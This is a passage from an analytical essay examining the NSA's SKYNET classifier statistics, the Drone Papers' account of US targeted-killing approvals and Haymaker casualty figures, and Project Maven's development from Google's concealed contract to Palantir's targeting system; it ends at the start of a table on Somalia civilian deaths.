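The proportion of false alarms to real finds matters more than the number of false alarms. Suppose that 100 of the 55 million selectors belonged to couriers. At this cut-off, the better forest would flag 50 of them and 4,400 other selectors, so about one in 90 flagged selectors would belong to a courier. At the 0.18 per cent false-alarm rate, the figure would be one in 2,000. Years earlier, Schneier's *Terrorists, Data Mining, and the Base Rate Fallacy* had endorsed this general argument and the psychologist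 Floyd Rudmin's conclusion that mass surveillance is "useless for finding terrorists".

That conclusion is too strong for SKYNET, if its error rates were accurate. In this example, a phone picked at random has a one in 550,000 chance of being a courier's, so a list on which one phone in 90 is a courier's improves the odds about 6,000 times. Such a list would help an agency decide which phones to examine next. If the agency used it to choose people to arrest, let alone kill, about 99 in 100 of those choices would be wrong.

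The rates are open to doubt, mainly because there were only seven couriers. A cut-off that "misses half" of them must fall around the fourth. If the forest found four of the seven, a standard 95 per cent calculation suggests that the true share of couriers it would find could be anywhere from about 18 to 90 per cent. One unusual courier would shift the result by 14 percentage points.

Even that calculation assumes that the seven were a random sample of al-Qaeda's couriers, but they were ones the NSA had already detected, and they worked for the same leadership. When the analysts grouped selectors by similarity, those linked to al-Qaeda's leaders mostly clustered together. The forest may therefore have learned to recognise the habits of one network, perhaps its particular routes. Withholding one courier at a time from the training data would not reveal this, because the other six would have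 shared the same habits. The forest could have missed a courier from another network, or one who had changed his routine.

The analysts also reported the mean reciprocal rank, on which the results looked weaker. They divided one by each hidden courier's position in the ranking, so first place scores 1 and tenth place 0.1, and averaged the scores. The average fell from 1/9.9 to 1/14 when they added the examples from intelligence reports, even though the false alarm rate improved. Neither forest can have ranked any of the seven couriers first, because a single first place would have brought the average to at least 1/7.

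The analysts also ran the forest on all 55 million selectors. Of the 500 with the highest scores, 21 were already "tasked", meaning under NSA surveillance. A random draw of 500 would have included 0.64 on average. The analysts took this as a sign that they were "on the right track". The result shows that the forest favoured the kind of phone that already interested the NSA, which is a looser test than finding couriers. The 0.64 figure implies that about one selector in 780 was tasked, or some 70,000 if that proportion held across the whole pool, and hardly any of those can have been couriers. According to The Intercept, the tasked selectors on the slide included those of alleged members of al-Qaeda and the Taliban, officers of Pakistan's intelligence service and someone identified only as a "Sikh Extremist". The analysts had no known answers against which to check the other 479 selectors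 in the top 500.

### Ahmad Zaidan

The analysts named one person as an example, Ahmad Muaffaq Zaidan. They wrote that the highest-scoring selector among those that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore probably belonged to him. The slide labelled him a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood and an employee of Al Jazeera. Zaidan, the network's Islamabad bureau chief, had interviewed bin Laden and other militant leaders. He told The Intercept that he "absolutely" did not belong to either organisation.

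Some press accounts said he had the highest score overall, which the slide does not support. But it is easy to see why he scored highly. A reporter who covers al-Qaeda travels to the cities where its members meet and takes calls from people who otherwise avoid the phone, which in metadata looks much like a courier's life. More phone records would not have solved the problem, because metadata leaves out the content, such as an interview or a request for comment, that would distinguish a reporter from a courier.

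Officials had apparently listed Zaidan as a terrorism suspect before the SKYNET experiment, since the slide included his number from the government's database of suspects. The presentation gave no evidence for the label. Letters found in bin Laden's compound suggest that Zaidan and bin Laden had a working relationship as journalist and source. In 2010 bin Laden told his deputies to get Zaidan's questions for a documentary and to stay out of the details of its production. He also worried that someone might hide a tracking chip in Zaidan's belongings.

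The analysts offered Zaidan's high score on the slide as evidence that the random forest worked, because he was already listed as a member of al-Qaeda. If that listing was wrong, they counted a false alarm as a success. When a classifier is checked against an agency's existing suspicions, it will appear more accurate if it repeats the agency's mistakes.

### An experiment or a targeting system?

SKYNET received little attention until February 2016, when Ars Technica published an article whose headline suggested that the programme might be killing thousands of innocent people. It quoted Patrick Ball, director of research at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, which uses statistics to study mass violence. Ball objected that there were very few known terrorists to train and test the model on. He said, in a remark that Nextgov repeated, that the NSA's assessment was "completely bullshit" if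 the agency had used the same records for both.

The harshest version of the criticism depends on whether the forest was tested on its own training examples. It does not apply to the seven couriers, because the slides describe testing on the one left out of training. For the ordinary selectors, the slides mention a random sample of 100,000 but do not make clear whether the same ones were used for both training and testing. A forest can classify its own training examples almost perfectly, so any overlap would have made the false alarm rate look far too low. Ball told SC Magazine, in more measured terms, that the random forest is a good algorithm but that the training data were insufficient and unrepresentative and the validation was inadequate. Judging by the slides, he was right on all of these points.

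The slides do not show whether anybody died because of a SKYNET score. Martin Robbins, replying in the Guardian, questioned whether and how the NSA's results had entered into decisions about strikes, according to Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones*. The slides support his doubts, since they report an experiment, call its results "preliminary" and mention no strike. Jim Treinen, a security researcher, told SC Magazine that he expected human analysts to make the final decisions, "or at least I would hope so", but this was an informed guess made without inside knowledge.

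The second deck shows that the courier models were among many tools in a larger programme. Five organisations within the NSA worked on SKYNET, in partnership with Harvard and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. Its software searched for people who had gone from Peshawar to Lahore and back in the past month, swapped SIM cards too often or only took incoming calls. The deck includes sample reports, one of them on journeys between Peshawar and Lahore in early November 2011. It also describes a "human in the loop" who was to evaluate and prioritise the results. Analysts would then check whether a traveller met the same people at each destination or moved with a companion.

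SKYNET was therefore a decision-support system, at least in design, and parts of it had moved beyond the laboratory by late 2011. Neither deck shows how thorough the human review was or what later decisions, if any, it led to. The NSA declined to answer The Intercept's questions about how it used the information. Linking the scores to a death would require a targeting file that cited them or an account from an insider who saw them used that way, and neither has become public.

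Zaidan tried to establish the connection in court in 2017, when he and Bilal Abdul Kareem, an American journalist who had survived five air attacks in Syria, sued the government, believing they were on its "Kill List" of people approved for lethal strikes. Government lawyers argued that Zaidan could not rely on a purportedly classified document. In *Zaidan v. Trump*, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia disagreed and allowed him to cite the leaked material. But it dismissed his claim because he had not alleged that anyone on the SKYNET list had been the target of a strike, and it called his conclusion "mere speculation presented as a fact".

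The ruling is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the judge was deciding whether Zaidan's complaint was plausible enough to proceed, and the government did not have to produce any records about SKYNET. As the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. District Court Holds U.S. Citizen Can Challenge His Inclusion* (2018) summarised the point, being in an intelligence database does not imply being on the Kill List. The judge let Kareem's case continue, but an appeals court dismissed it in January 2021, as Klehm (2021) reported in *D.C. Circuit Dismisses "Kill List" Case for Lack of Standing*. The litigation did not establish how the government used either man's data.

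According to Just Security's article, SKYNET probably supplied one kind of intelligence among several, but its errors could still do harm. Additional Protocol I, an international treaty on the laws of war, requires an attacker to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, but the Pentagon's legal manual at the time rejected this presumption. Automation bias could lead an analyst to read a flagged man's ambiguous journey as suspicious, and a commander may then count the score and the analyst's opinion as two independent pieces of evidence. Whether this happened with SKYNET is unknown. American forces did carry out strikes based on phone signals, and documents from another leak, published in October 2015, described how officials chose and approved the targets.

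## The Drone Papers: how targets were chosen and who was killed

On 15 October 2015 The Intercept published the Drone Papers, a series of articles about American operations to kill or capture suspected terrorists between 2011 and 2013. It listed four leaked documents alongside the articles. Two were slide decks from a Pentagon study of operations in Yemen and Somalia, a long version from February 2013 and a summary from that May. A third deck covered Operation Haymaker, a campaign in north-eastern Afghanistan. The fourth document, a Top Secret "watchlist", showed how drone personnel's screens linked SIM card and handset codes to named people.

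Daniel Hale, an intelligence analyst who later went to prison for the leak, gave the documents to The Intercept and described the work to it. The Intercept did not name him. His remarks are insider testimony, and the slides support only some of them.

The Drone Papers concern remotely piloted aircraft. People chose the targets, approved the strikes and fired the missiles. The documents show how officials used phone data to decide whom to kill, but they contain almost nothing about machine autonomy. The summary of the Yemen and Somalia study mentions no software that scores suspects as SKYNET did.

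### From nomination to strike

One slide in the summary, The Intercept's *Small Footprint Operations 5/13* (2015), describes a two-stage approval process. Analysts in Task Force 48-4, the special operations unit responsible for Yemen and Somalia, first gathered the evidence against one person and summarized it on a "baseball card". They added a plan for the operation and sent the package to the regional military command, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the defense secretary, then to the president's senior security advisers and their deputies, and finally to the president, according to The Intercept's *The Kill Chain*.

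If the president agreed, the task force had 60 days to act. In this second stage, it had to find the person in a place where the estimated risk to bystanders was low. It also needed "near certainty" that the target was present, based on two forms of intelligence with no contradictory intelligence. The regional command, the host country's government, and the American ambassador and CIA station chief there all had to consent, and any of them could stop the strike by objecting.

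President Obama therefore approved targets, while others decided on individual strikes. Some earlier press accounts said he signed off on each strike outside Afghanistan and Pakistan. Cora Currier, who wrote the article on the approval process, said in Democracy Now!'s *Precisely Wrong* (2015) that he more likely signed the packages and left the rest to the military chain of command. At the end of June 2012, there were 16 approved targets in Yemen and four in Somalia.

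Approval took an average of 79 days for the ten plans the study could measure, according to The Intercept's *Small Footprint Operations 2/13* (2015). More than half took 36 days or less, but one took 274. The Intercept's overview gave the average as 58 days, which excludes that plan.

The same deck puts the average time from approval to strike at 8.3 months, much longer than 60 days. Of the 14 people on the approved list on 1 January 2012, 11 were still on it when the study period ended that summer. Officials must have renewed many of the approvals or repeated the process. A former special operations officer told The Intercept that analysts had to rebuild the case from the start if an approval expired, which could create pressure to strike before then.

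The government said publicly that it killed only people who posed a "continuing, imminent threat". The ACLU, a civil-liberties group, noted that officials had never publicly defined "imminence", and it treated the 60-day time limit as a clue to what they meant. The longer waits strengthen that criticism because they suggest that officials regarded some people as targets for most of a year.

The White House announced in May 2013 that a strike required near certainty that no civilian would be hurt, but the slide applies "near certainty" only to the target's presence. This apparent contradiction is not evidence that officials broke the new rules, because the study examined operations from 2011 and 2012, before the announcement, and the slide may describe older, looser rules.

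The study follows one man in Yemen, code-named Objective Rhodes, through the whole process. He was probably Fahd Saleh al-Anjaf al-Harithi, an alleged al-Qaeda facilitator. Government lawyers cleared him as a target in 2010. On 23 April 2012 a strike wounded him and killed two other people, whom the slide lists as enemies. On 3 July analysts recognised his voice and located him at 7:13 a.m. An aircraft began following a vehicle at 8:25, and at 9:08 analysts recorded near certainty that he was in it. The missile struck at 12:51, and surveillance continued until his burial at 3 p.m.

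### Phones and cameras

Analysts generally started from intercepted communications, as they did with Rhodes on his last morning. Signals intelligence, often from foreign governments, supplied 57 per cent of the references in the baseball cards and about two-thirds of the leads the task force used to find its targets. Aircraft could carry GILGAMESH, a device that imitated a mobile-phone mast. According to The Intercept's *A Visual Glossary*, it forced a target's phone to connect, then used the phone's signals to locate it.

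A tracked phone may not be with its owner. Hale said analysts often attributed a selector to the wrong person and might discover months later that they had been following the phone of a target's mother. Michael Flynn, who headed the Defense Intelligence Agency from 2012 to 2014, made a similar criticism in The Intercept's *Firing Blind*. He said other sources had to confirm that the person was there, because "what you really intercepted was the phone".

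The rule requiring two forms of intelligence should have caught some of these errors, but the two were not always independent. Video supported every completed operation in the study, and operators frequently used a phone signal to decide where to point the camera. Analysts could then see a man there and sometimes a distinctive feature. They noted heavy strides and a slight limp in the case of Bilal el-Berjawi, whom a drone killed in Somalia in January 2012. But if analysts had linked a phone to the wrong name, video of whoever was carrying it might well have seemed to confirm the mistake.

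Phone data were also sparse in Somalia and Yemen, where the military received 160 and 50 reports a month from mobile-phone data, compared with about 8,900 in Afghanistan.

Aircraft were also in short supply. The military measures surveillance in "orbits", each of which provides round-the-clock coverage. The task force averaged 2.8 orbits over Yemen against an approved requirement of six, and 0.9 over Somalia against three. Targets were typically about 450 kilometres from an airfield in Yemen and more than 1,000 in Somalia, so aircraft spent half their flight time in transit. When commanders massed aircraft for a strike, they lost sight of other targets. The study called this gap a "blink" and warned that analysts then had to start looking for those people again.

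The study's sponsors had reasons to stress these shortages. Key lawmakers regarded the Pentagon task force that produced it as an advocate for more surveillance aircraft, and the administration was publicly considering moving most of the drone programme from the CIA to the Pentagon. The orbit counts came from operational logs and are probably reliable, but the number of orbits needed was a judgement. One calculation in the study put it at nine for Yemen.

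In many cases, poor intelligence led crews to hold fire because they could not confirm who the target was, as Jurecic (2015) noted in *What The Intercept Found in "The Drone Papers"*, an article for the national-security law site Lawfare. The study treats weak identification as a cause of missed opportunities and gives no count of mistaken killings. The Intercept's claim that faulty signals intelligence was a primary cause of civilian deaths therefore rests on Hale's testimony. Outside investigators did document wrongful deaths, including a September 2012 strike in Yemen that killed 12 civilians and no alleged militants, but the slides do not show what went wrong.

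### What the Haymaker figures count

The most widely quoted numbers come from Afghanistan, where American forces had more informants and a less restrictive approval process. The Intercept's *Manhunting in the Hindu Kush* took them from two tallies in the Haymaker deck. One covers five months in 2012, which Jurecic dates to May through September. In that time, 27 airstrikes killed 155 people and achieved 19 "jackpots", the military's term for getting the person it was after. The other covers the 14 months from January 2012 to the end of February 2013 and lists 219 deaths and 35 jackpots.

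The five-month table does not show whether the count of the dead includes the jackpots, so there are two ways to calculate the share of people killed who were not the intended targets.

| | Five months (May–September 2012) | Fourteen months (January 2012–February 2013) |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths in airstrikes | 155 | 219 |
| Jackpots | 19 | 35 |
| Not the target, if deaths include jackpots | 136 of 155 (88%) | 184 of 219 (84%) |
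| Not the target, if jackpots are extra | 155 of 174 (89%) | 219 of 254 (86%) |

The famous figure of "almost 9 out of 10" covers only the five months when the campaign was most intense. The share for the whole period was about 85 per cent. If the two tallies are consistent, it was between 75 and 80 per cent in the other nine months.

Press accounts blurred the difference between the two periods. ZNetwork's *Obama's Drone Crimes* applied the 90 per cent figure to the 14-month totals and described the 219 as deaths in addition to the 35. Fortune (2015) gave around 80 per cent for the longer period, which is roughly what its rounded total of 200 deaths implies. The Intercept itself was inconsistent, writing "no more than" 35 jackpots in one passage and "at least" 35 in another.

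Two details suggest that the death totals include the jackpots. In November 2012 a drone killed a man whom analysts took to be Qari Munib, a Taliban subcommander. The summary of that strike recorded a total of one enemy killed while confirmation of the jackpot was still pending, so the one death counted was that of the presumed target. The deck also has portraits of 30 people the campaign killed or captured, and 24 of the portraits carry the same "enemy killed" stamp. The lower percentage in each column is therefore more likely to be right.

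Neither percentage measures how often the military misidentified its target. Hale said every mission set out to find one person. On that basis, the 27 strikes had 27 intended targets and killed 19 of them, which matches the 70 per cent success rate in the deck. If all 27 had succeeded and the same number of people had died, 128 of the 155 dead, or 83 per cent, would still not have been the intended targets. The high figure mostly reflects how many people were near each target when the missile hit. Each strike killed nearly six people on average.

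In the same five months, 27 ground raids captured 61 people, 13 of them jackpots, and reportedly killed two. The comparison suggests that airstrikes killed many more people per target, but commanders may have chosen airstrikes for places where a raid was too dangerous.

The jackpots were often minor figures. According to the deck, the strikes had "successfully killed one [al Qaeda] target per year" and al Qaeda easily recovered. Many of the other targets belonged to the Taliban or local armed groups.

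### "Enemy killed in action"

The military labelled all 155 of the dead in the five-month table EKIA, "enemy killed in action". According to Hale, staff used this label by default unless evidence showed that the person was not a man of military age or not an unlawful combatant. He accepted that the label could sometimes cover women and children, but thought the Haymaker dead were more likely to be groups of men or teenage boys.

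The slides show the label but not the rule behind it. Jurecic considered the practice confirmed because the New York Times had reported in 2012 that the government counted all military-age males in a strike zone as combatants unless proven otherwise. Two insider accounts make the rule credible, at least as a common practice.

The label does not prove that the dead were fighters, but they were not necessarily civilians. "Not the intended target" could describe an armed bodyguard or a farmer passing by. Some coverage did not make this distinction. Barajas (2015), in *Whistleblower releases documents into U.S. military's drone program*, wrote that nearly 90 per cent of the dead were unintended casualties, and The Intercept itself called them "bystanders".

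Jurecic's main objection was that The Intercept had merged two different groups, non-combatants and unidentified combatants. If a missile aimed at a known commander destroys a convoy, the other men in it are probably fighters, and the laws of war may permit killing them even if nobody knows their names. Jurecic accepted that some of the dead may have been mislabelled civilians.

Hale drew the opposite conclusion from the same facts. He called it a "leap of faith" to fire at a target in a group, because that treats closeness to the target as evidence of guilt. Travelling with the target in an armed convoy suggests membership of a group much more strongly than sleeping in the same compound or standing in the same village street. The published totals do not separate these cases, so they cannot settle the dispute.

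Other evidence suggests that civilian deaths in the region were a real possibility. Larry Lewis, who studied civilian casualties for the US military, found that drone strikes in Afghanistan were ten times more likely to kill civilians than strikes by conventional aircraft. The United Nations reported that civilian casualties from drones there tripled between 2012 and 2013. In the fiscal years 2011 to 2013, American forces made payments for 27 deaths, including those of at least four children, in Kunar, one of the provinces in the campaign. But the payment records do not link any death to Haymaker, and some may have resulted from ground raids. The number of civilians among the 219 is unknown.

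Even after a strike, it could be unclear who had been killed. The request to kill Munib listed a confidence level of nine to ten out of ten. Five days after the drone strike, NATO announced that Afghan and coalition troops had killed him in an operation the day before. Either NATO misdescribed the drone strike or the drone had killed someone else.

Jurecic also argued that the documents contained little new information and that readers would find in them what they already believed. The first criticism is fair for the broad picture, since journalists had already described the president's role and the counting of military-age men, but it undervalues operational details such as the waiting times and orbit counts. Readers did interpret those details differently. Adam Klein, another commentator, found the slow approvals "reassuring" because they suggested careful, individual decisions, while Jurecic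 agreed only that the decisions had not been hasty.

### The official record of 2016

The government published its own casualty figures on 1 July 2016, less than nine months after the leak. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence counted 473 strikes outside "areas of active hostilities" between January 2009 and the end of 2015. It estimated that the strikes killed between 2,372 and 2,581 combatants and between 64 and 116 non-combatants, which would make civilians roughly 2 to 5 per cent of the dead.

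This is consistent with the Haymaker figures. The official count excluded Afghanistan, and it divided the dead into combatants and non-combatants, whereas the slides separated targets from everyone else. Deaths per strike were similar, at between five and six. If each of the 473 strikes had been aimed at one person, more than 80 per cent of the people they killed would also have been "not the intended target". Some of the strikes were in fact aimed at unidentified groups whose behaviour looked suspicious, so the calculation shows only that a low civilian share and a high unintended share can both be true.

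The official estimate of civilian deaths is harder to reconcile with outside counts. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, which compiles reports of strikes, counted at least 55 civilians among at least 293 people killed in Yemen in 2011 and 2012. That is close to the government's minimum for several countries over seven years. The intelligence office acknowledged that estimates from non-governmental groups ran from 200 to slightly more than 900, and said it had information those groups lacked. It also denied treating every military-age man near a target as a combatant. Because the office did not break its totals down by country, year or strike, outsiders could not tell which incidents accounted for the difference.

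In August 2016, after the ACLU sued under freedom-of-information law, the government also released a redacted version of the internal policy guidance that Obama had approved in May 2013. The Intercept's *White House Finally Releases Its Playbook for Killing and Capturing Terror Suspects* (2016) noted that the rules had been in force for three years. The guidance required near certainty that the target was present and that no non-combatant would be hurt. It also changed the president's role. He approved the overall plan for operations, but had to decide on an individual target only if senior officials disagreed or the target was an American.

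The guidance is an authoritative source for the rules from 2013 onwards, and it confirms that several agencies reviewed each nomination. It contains no data on how long those reviews took, how many people were on the list or how often crews failed to identify a target. The leaked slides provide those details for Yemen and Somalia in 2011 and 2012.

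## Project Maven: an announced programme with a hidden contractor

The Drone Papers described a military short of surveillance aircraft, but by 2017 the Pentagon's drones were recording more video than analysts could watch. The Department of Defense memo *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), signed by Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work on 26 April, set up a team to apply machine learning to the footage. The team's first task was to "augment or automate" the analysis of drone video for the campaign against Islamic State (ISIS).

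Maven's existence was never secret. Breaking Defense (2017) published the memo within days. Later that year Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran the project, told a conference that the software would be in a war zone by the end of December and might let one analyst do the work of two or three. He said the Pentagon could build it only with "commercial partners", but the Department of Defense's account of his speech, *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End*, did not name them. He also said that AI would not select targets in combat "any time soon".

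### What the software did

Maven began with computer vision, software that recognises objects in images. Analysts and a data-labelling company marked objects in archived footage, and developers used this footage to train neural networks to find 38 classes of object. In live video, the software drew a box around each object it recognised, labelled it and tracked it. Another program, Minotaur, worked out the objects' coordinates and plotted them on a map, a job analysts had done by hand.

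General Jack Shanahan, who oversaw Maven, discussed its first use in Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017). That December, at "an undisclosed location in the Middle East", the software correctly identified people, cars and types of building about 60 per cent of the time. The figure rose to about 80 per cent after just over a week and several updates.

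These percentages are hard to interpret because the article does not separate wrong labels from missed objects. If 100 vehicles pass the camera and the software labels 50 objects as vehicles, 40 of them correctly, then 80% of its labels are right but it has missed 60 vehicles. Even when the software correctly recognised a car, analysts had to judge whether the people inside were fighters.

### Google's part

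On 6 March 2018, the technology site Gizmodo reported that Google was working on Maven, in *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones* (Conger and Cameron, 2018). Its sources were not authorised to speak publicly. Information about the project had appeared on an internal Google mailing list the week before and caused an uproar among employees. Google confirmed its role the same day, according to *Defense Department Is Using Google's AI Tech to Help With Drone Surveillance* (Vanian, 2018).

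Also that day, The Intercept's *Google Is Quietly Providing AI Technology for Drone Strike Targeting Project* (2018) disclosed that the contract ran through ECS Federal, a staffing company in Virginia, an arrangement that hid Google's name. A Google spokesperson said the technology flagged images for human review and was "for non-offensive uses only".

*Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (The Intercept, 31 May 2018) published emails from September 2017 showing that the concealment was deliberate. Aileen Black, who led Google's sales to the government, told colleagues that the contract barred press releases without mutual consent and that the Pentagon would not mention Google without the company's approval. Fei-Fei Li, chief scientist at Google's cloud business, warned that the deal would be "red meat to the media". Black thought Google should announce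 the deal because its role "will eventually get out". Google did not, and the news came out about six months later. Google's role therefore stayed secret at least partly because of a commercial agreement rather than classification.

The emails also contradicted what Google had told its staff about the contract's value. Diane Greene, who ran the cloud business, had said at a company meeting that the contract was "only" for $9 million. Black valued the whole deal at $25 million to $30 million, of which Google would get $15 million over 18 months. She added that, as the programme grew, "spend is budgeted at 250 M per year".

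The Intercept took the $250 million to be Google's expected annual revenue, but Black's wording could also refer to the Pentagon's spending on the whole programme. In that case, Google would have received $125 million to $150 million a year if it had kept the same share as in the first deal. Either way, executives expected far more than $9 million. Greene's figure is close to one year's income from the initial contract, which may be where it came from, but it left out the growth that made the work attractive.

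Black had also worried that freedom-of-information requests would expose the company, and wrote of "the need to keep Google under the radar". When a reporter requested records on Google's work, which a few leaked emails had already revealed, the Pentagon found 5,000 pages and withheld them all, The Intercept (2019) reported. It relied mainly on a law protecting "critical infrastructure security information", which the article noted was largely written for things like explosives and pipelines. Steven Aftergood, an expert on government secrecy at the Federation of American Scientists, doubted that all 5,000 pages had to be withheld.

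### The protest and the move to Palantir

By May 2018 some 3,100 Google employees had signed a protest letter, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon’s Big AI Program, Maven, Already Hunts Data in Middle East, Africa* (2018), and about a dozen resigned. The letter asked Google to cancel the contract and renounce "warfare technology". On 1 June, the day after the emails appeared, Google told staff that it would not renew the contract. It then published principles that included a pledge not to develop AI for weapons.

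The protest changed who built Maven but did not stop it. According to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's history of the programme, Google's algorithms stayed in use in Afghanistan until the contract ended in 2019. Another company then maintained them until early 2020, when Apple bought the company and ended the work.

Cukor had also wanted Google to build the display where officers would see the results, a sort of "Google Earth for war", as Manson put it in an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*. He turned instead to Palantir, a data-analysis company whose software he had used in Afghanistan. Palantir and several competitors developed pilots over about six months, and Palantir's became the Maven Smart System. Early users had viewed Maven's detections in whatever video software they already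 had. The new platform combined these detections with other intelligence on one screen, which operations staff could use to direct strikes.

The Army's 18th Airborne Corps began testing the system for targeting in 2020. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the corps used it to find Russian targets and passed their approximate locations to Ukrainian forces. American officers called the targets "points of interest" to avoid implying that the United States was fighting Russia. Kraus writes that they sent 70 on some days and 267 on the busiest day.

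All the American military services now use Maven, and NATO bought its own version in 2025. By March 2026 the American system also used a large language model, Anthropic's Claude, to analyse data and recommend targets, according to The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026). Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then head of the agency that had taken over much of Maven, said in 2025 that the system could make 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. If 20 people divided these equally, each would have 72 seconds per recommendation.

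Maven Smart System is still a decision-support system, because a commander makes the final decision to strike, but people do less than they used to. Manson, who watched its developers at work in 2023 and 2024, counted six points in their decision cycle that involved a person. Software was replacing the person at three of them, and the person was becoming a supervisor at another. One officer described approving the software's conclusions in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept."

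### Why the 2026 protest failed

Google dropped its public pledge on weapons in February 2025. In April 2026, after the Pentagon's 2025 contracts with several AI companies, news leaked that Google was about to let the military use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". Close to 600 employees signed an open letter against the deal, later rising to about 1,000. Google went ahead and, according to *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026), told staff that it "proudly" worked with the military.

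Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, said layoffs had weakened employees' position. She also said that after 2018 Google shut down its internal social network and many internal mailing lists, which made it harder for employees to organise. A researcher at Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, said many colleagues did not know about the new deal because management had never clearly announced it. These changes may also make leaks less likely, since Google's part in Maven came out after employees discussed it on a mailing list.

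Both explanations come from opponents of the deal. The market had also changed. OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted similar terms, so the Pentagon had plenty of alternatives. After Anthropic refused, the Pentagon labelled it a "supply chain risk" and ordered the military and its contractors to stop using its products within six months. Anthropic challenged this in court. In 2018 Google's managers had more to fear from their own staff, but now they could point to what had happened to Anthropic.

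### What the leaks missed

The Google leaks revealed who was building Maven and how much money the company expected, but very little about what happened when soldiers used it. Much of that came out eight years later in Manson's book, *Project Maven* (W. W. Norton, March 2026). Cukor took a long time to decide to speak on the record, and then talked to her every Friday for a year.

Manson reported that Maven reached Iraq, Syria and Somalia in December 2017. In Somalia, the team installed it at Baledogle, an airbase where American special forces were stationed. One team member knew a commander there, and Manson told Hendrix that Somalia also appealed to the team because a failure "wouldn't ruffle so many feathers".

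The first version failed. It assessed each frame of video separately, so the boxes around objects flickered as it found an object in one frame and lost it in the next. It also marked everything it could, which distracted the analysts, and they soon disconnected it. The Maven team sent someone who understood drone analysis to work alongside them and adjust the software. Opinions began to change during a live raid, when an algorithm spotted a person hiding in bushes whom no human screener had seen. Even so, more than half of Maven's detections were wrong, according to Kraus. Manson also found that the first models' accuracy fell below 30 per cent in unfamiliar terrain and sometimes below 10 per cent.

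These figures look much worse than Shanahan's official figure of 80 per cent, but both could be true. His figure described one site after a week of adjustments, and the sources may have measured accuracy differently.

Kraus wonders whether Manson's sources gave her a curated view, a reasonable worry because the book depends heavily on the people who ran the programme. Their accounts of flickering boxes and disconnected software are more credible because they are embarrassing. The story of the person in the bushes is the kind Maven's supporters would want to tell, and one success does not show how often the software helped.

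In May 2018 Lieutenant Colonel Garry Floyd, the project's deputy chief, told a conference that Maven was at "five or six locations" under the commands responsible for Africa and the Middle East. He said Africa Command had been using it since December. Manson later identified the country, Somalia, and the base.

The "undisclosed location in the Middle East" may have been Somalia. Shanahan said the team refined the algorithm six times in about eight days, and Floyd told Defense Daily that the team retrained it about six times in five days on the "first deployment" to Africa Command. Government Executive reported that the training footage came from the Middle East and that the software was then used in a different region with unfamiliar scrub and animals. But Manson reported that Maven was in Iraq and Syria that same month, so the similarity between these accounts is only suggestive.

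Her account also contradicts officials' assurances that Maven had nothing to do with targeting. Work told her that he had always seen AI as a route to autonomy, including systems that would identify targets and match them with weapons. She concluded that targeting was the intention from the start. The protesters at Google had suspected this, but could not prove it in their emails and petition.

Her most serious new claim concerns the October 2019 raid on the compound of ISIS leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, near the Syrian village of Barisha. She reports that Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an article for Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, connects this vehicle with one carrying three farm labourers. The survivor, Barakat, told the US broadcaster NPR that the attack blew off his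 right arm and killed his two friends. The military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

If it was the same vehicle, the software worked as intended, because there was a vehicle on the road. According to Barakat, the mistake came when people decided the vehicle was a threat. Better object detection would not have prevented that mistake, and the detection may have contributed to the attack by drawing attention to the vehicle.

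The table shows how long each fact about Maven took to become public.

| Fact | True from | Public from | How it came out | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maven existed | April 2017 | April 2017 | Official memo | Days |
| Forces were using it | December 2017 | December 2017 | Official statements | Weeks at most |
| Google was helping to build it | September 2017 or earlier | March 2018 | Google employees | About six months |
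| Africa Command was using it | December 2017 | May 2018 | Official statement | Five months |
| It was at a base in Somalia | December 2017 | March 2026 | Manson's book | Over eight years |
| Its first users in Somalia disconnected it | Soon after December 2017 | March 2026 | Manson's book | About eight years |
| It had a part in the Baghdadi raid | October 2019 | March 2026 | Manson's book | Over six years |

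### The strikes of February 2024

On the night of 2 February 2024, American aircraft attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, after a drone killed three people at an American base in Jordan. Later that month Schuyler Moore, chief technology officer of Central Command, told Bloomberg that Maven had helped find the targets. "We've been using computer vision to identify where there might be threats," she said. According to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), no American official had previously said this publicly about particular strikes.

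One of the strikes hit a parked car in Iraq and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who was standing a few metres away. The Pentagon sent his family a condolence letter in January 2025. Later that year it acknowledged one civilian casualty from the night's attacks, whom Airwars identified as al-Rawi.

When Airwars and The Independent asked whether AI had contributed to his death, a Central Command spokesperson first said that an internal investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process". The spokesperson then said the command had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes Moore had described.

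The second answer undermines the first, because an investigation can rule out AI only if someone recorded where the target came from. Airwars, which has read hundreds of the military's civilian-harm assessments, found that they had not examined the technology used to select targets. But Moore did not say that software had proposed every target that night, so there is still no proof that al-Rawi died in an AI-assisted strike.

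Central Command may have been avoiding the question, but if its second answer was honest, there may be no file to leak. Manson was told that systems like Maven could improve accountability because they tag every piece of data. Whitworth's agency has since adopted a standard label for AI-generated intelligence. These tags and labels can improve accountability only if they stay with a target through to the strike report.

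### Counting civilian deaths in Somalia

Airwars used Manson's date for Maven's arrival in Somalia to look for the programme's effects. In an article published jointly with The Intercept on 18 November 2026, Shabibi compared Airwars' records of alleged American strikes there in the two years before December 2017 with those in the two years after. The counts in the table come from a summary of the article, Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026). Deaths per strike and the last column are calculated from those counts.

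| | Two years before Maven | Two years after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
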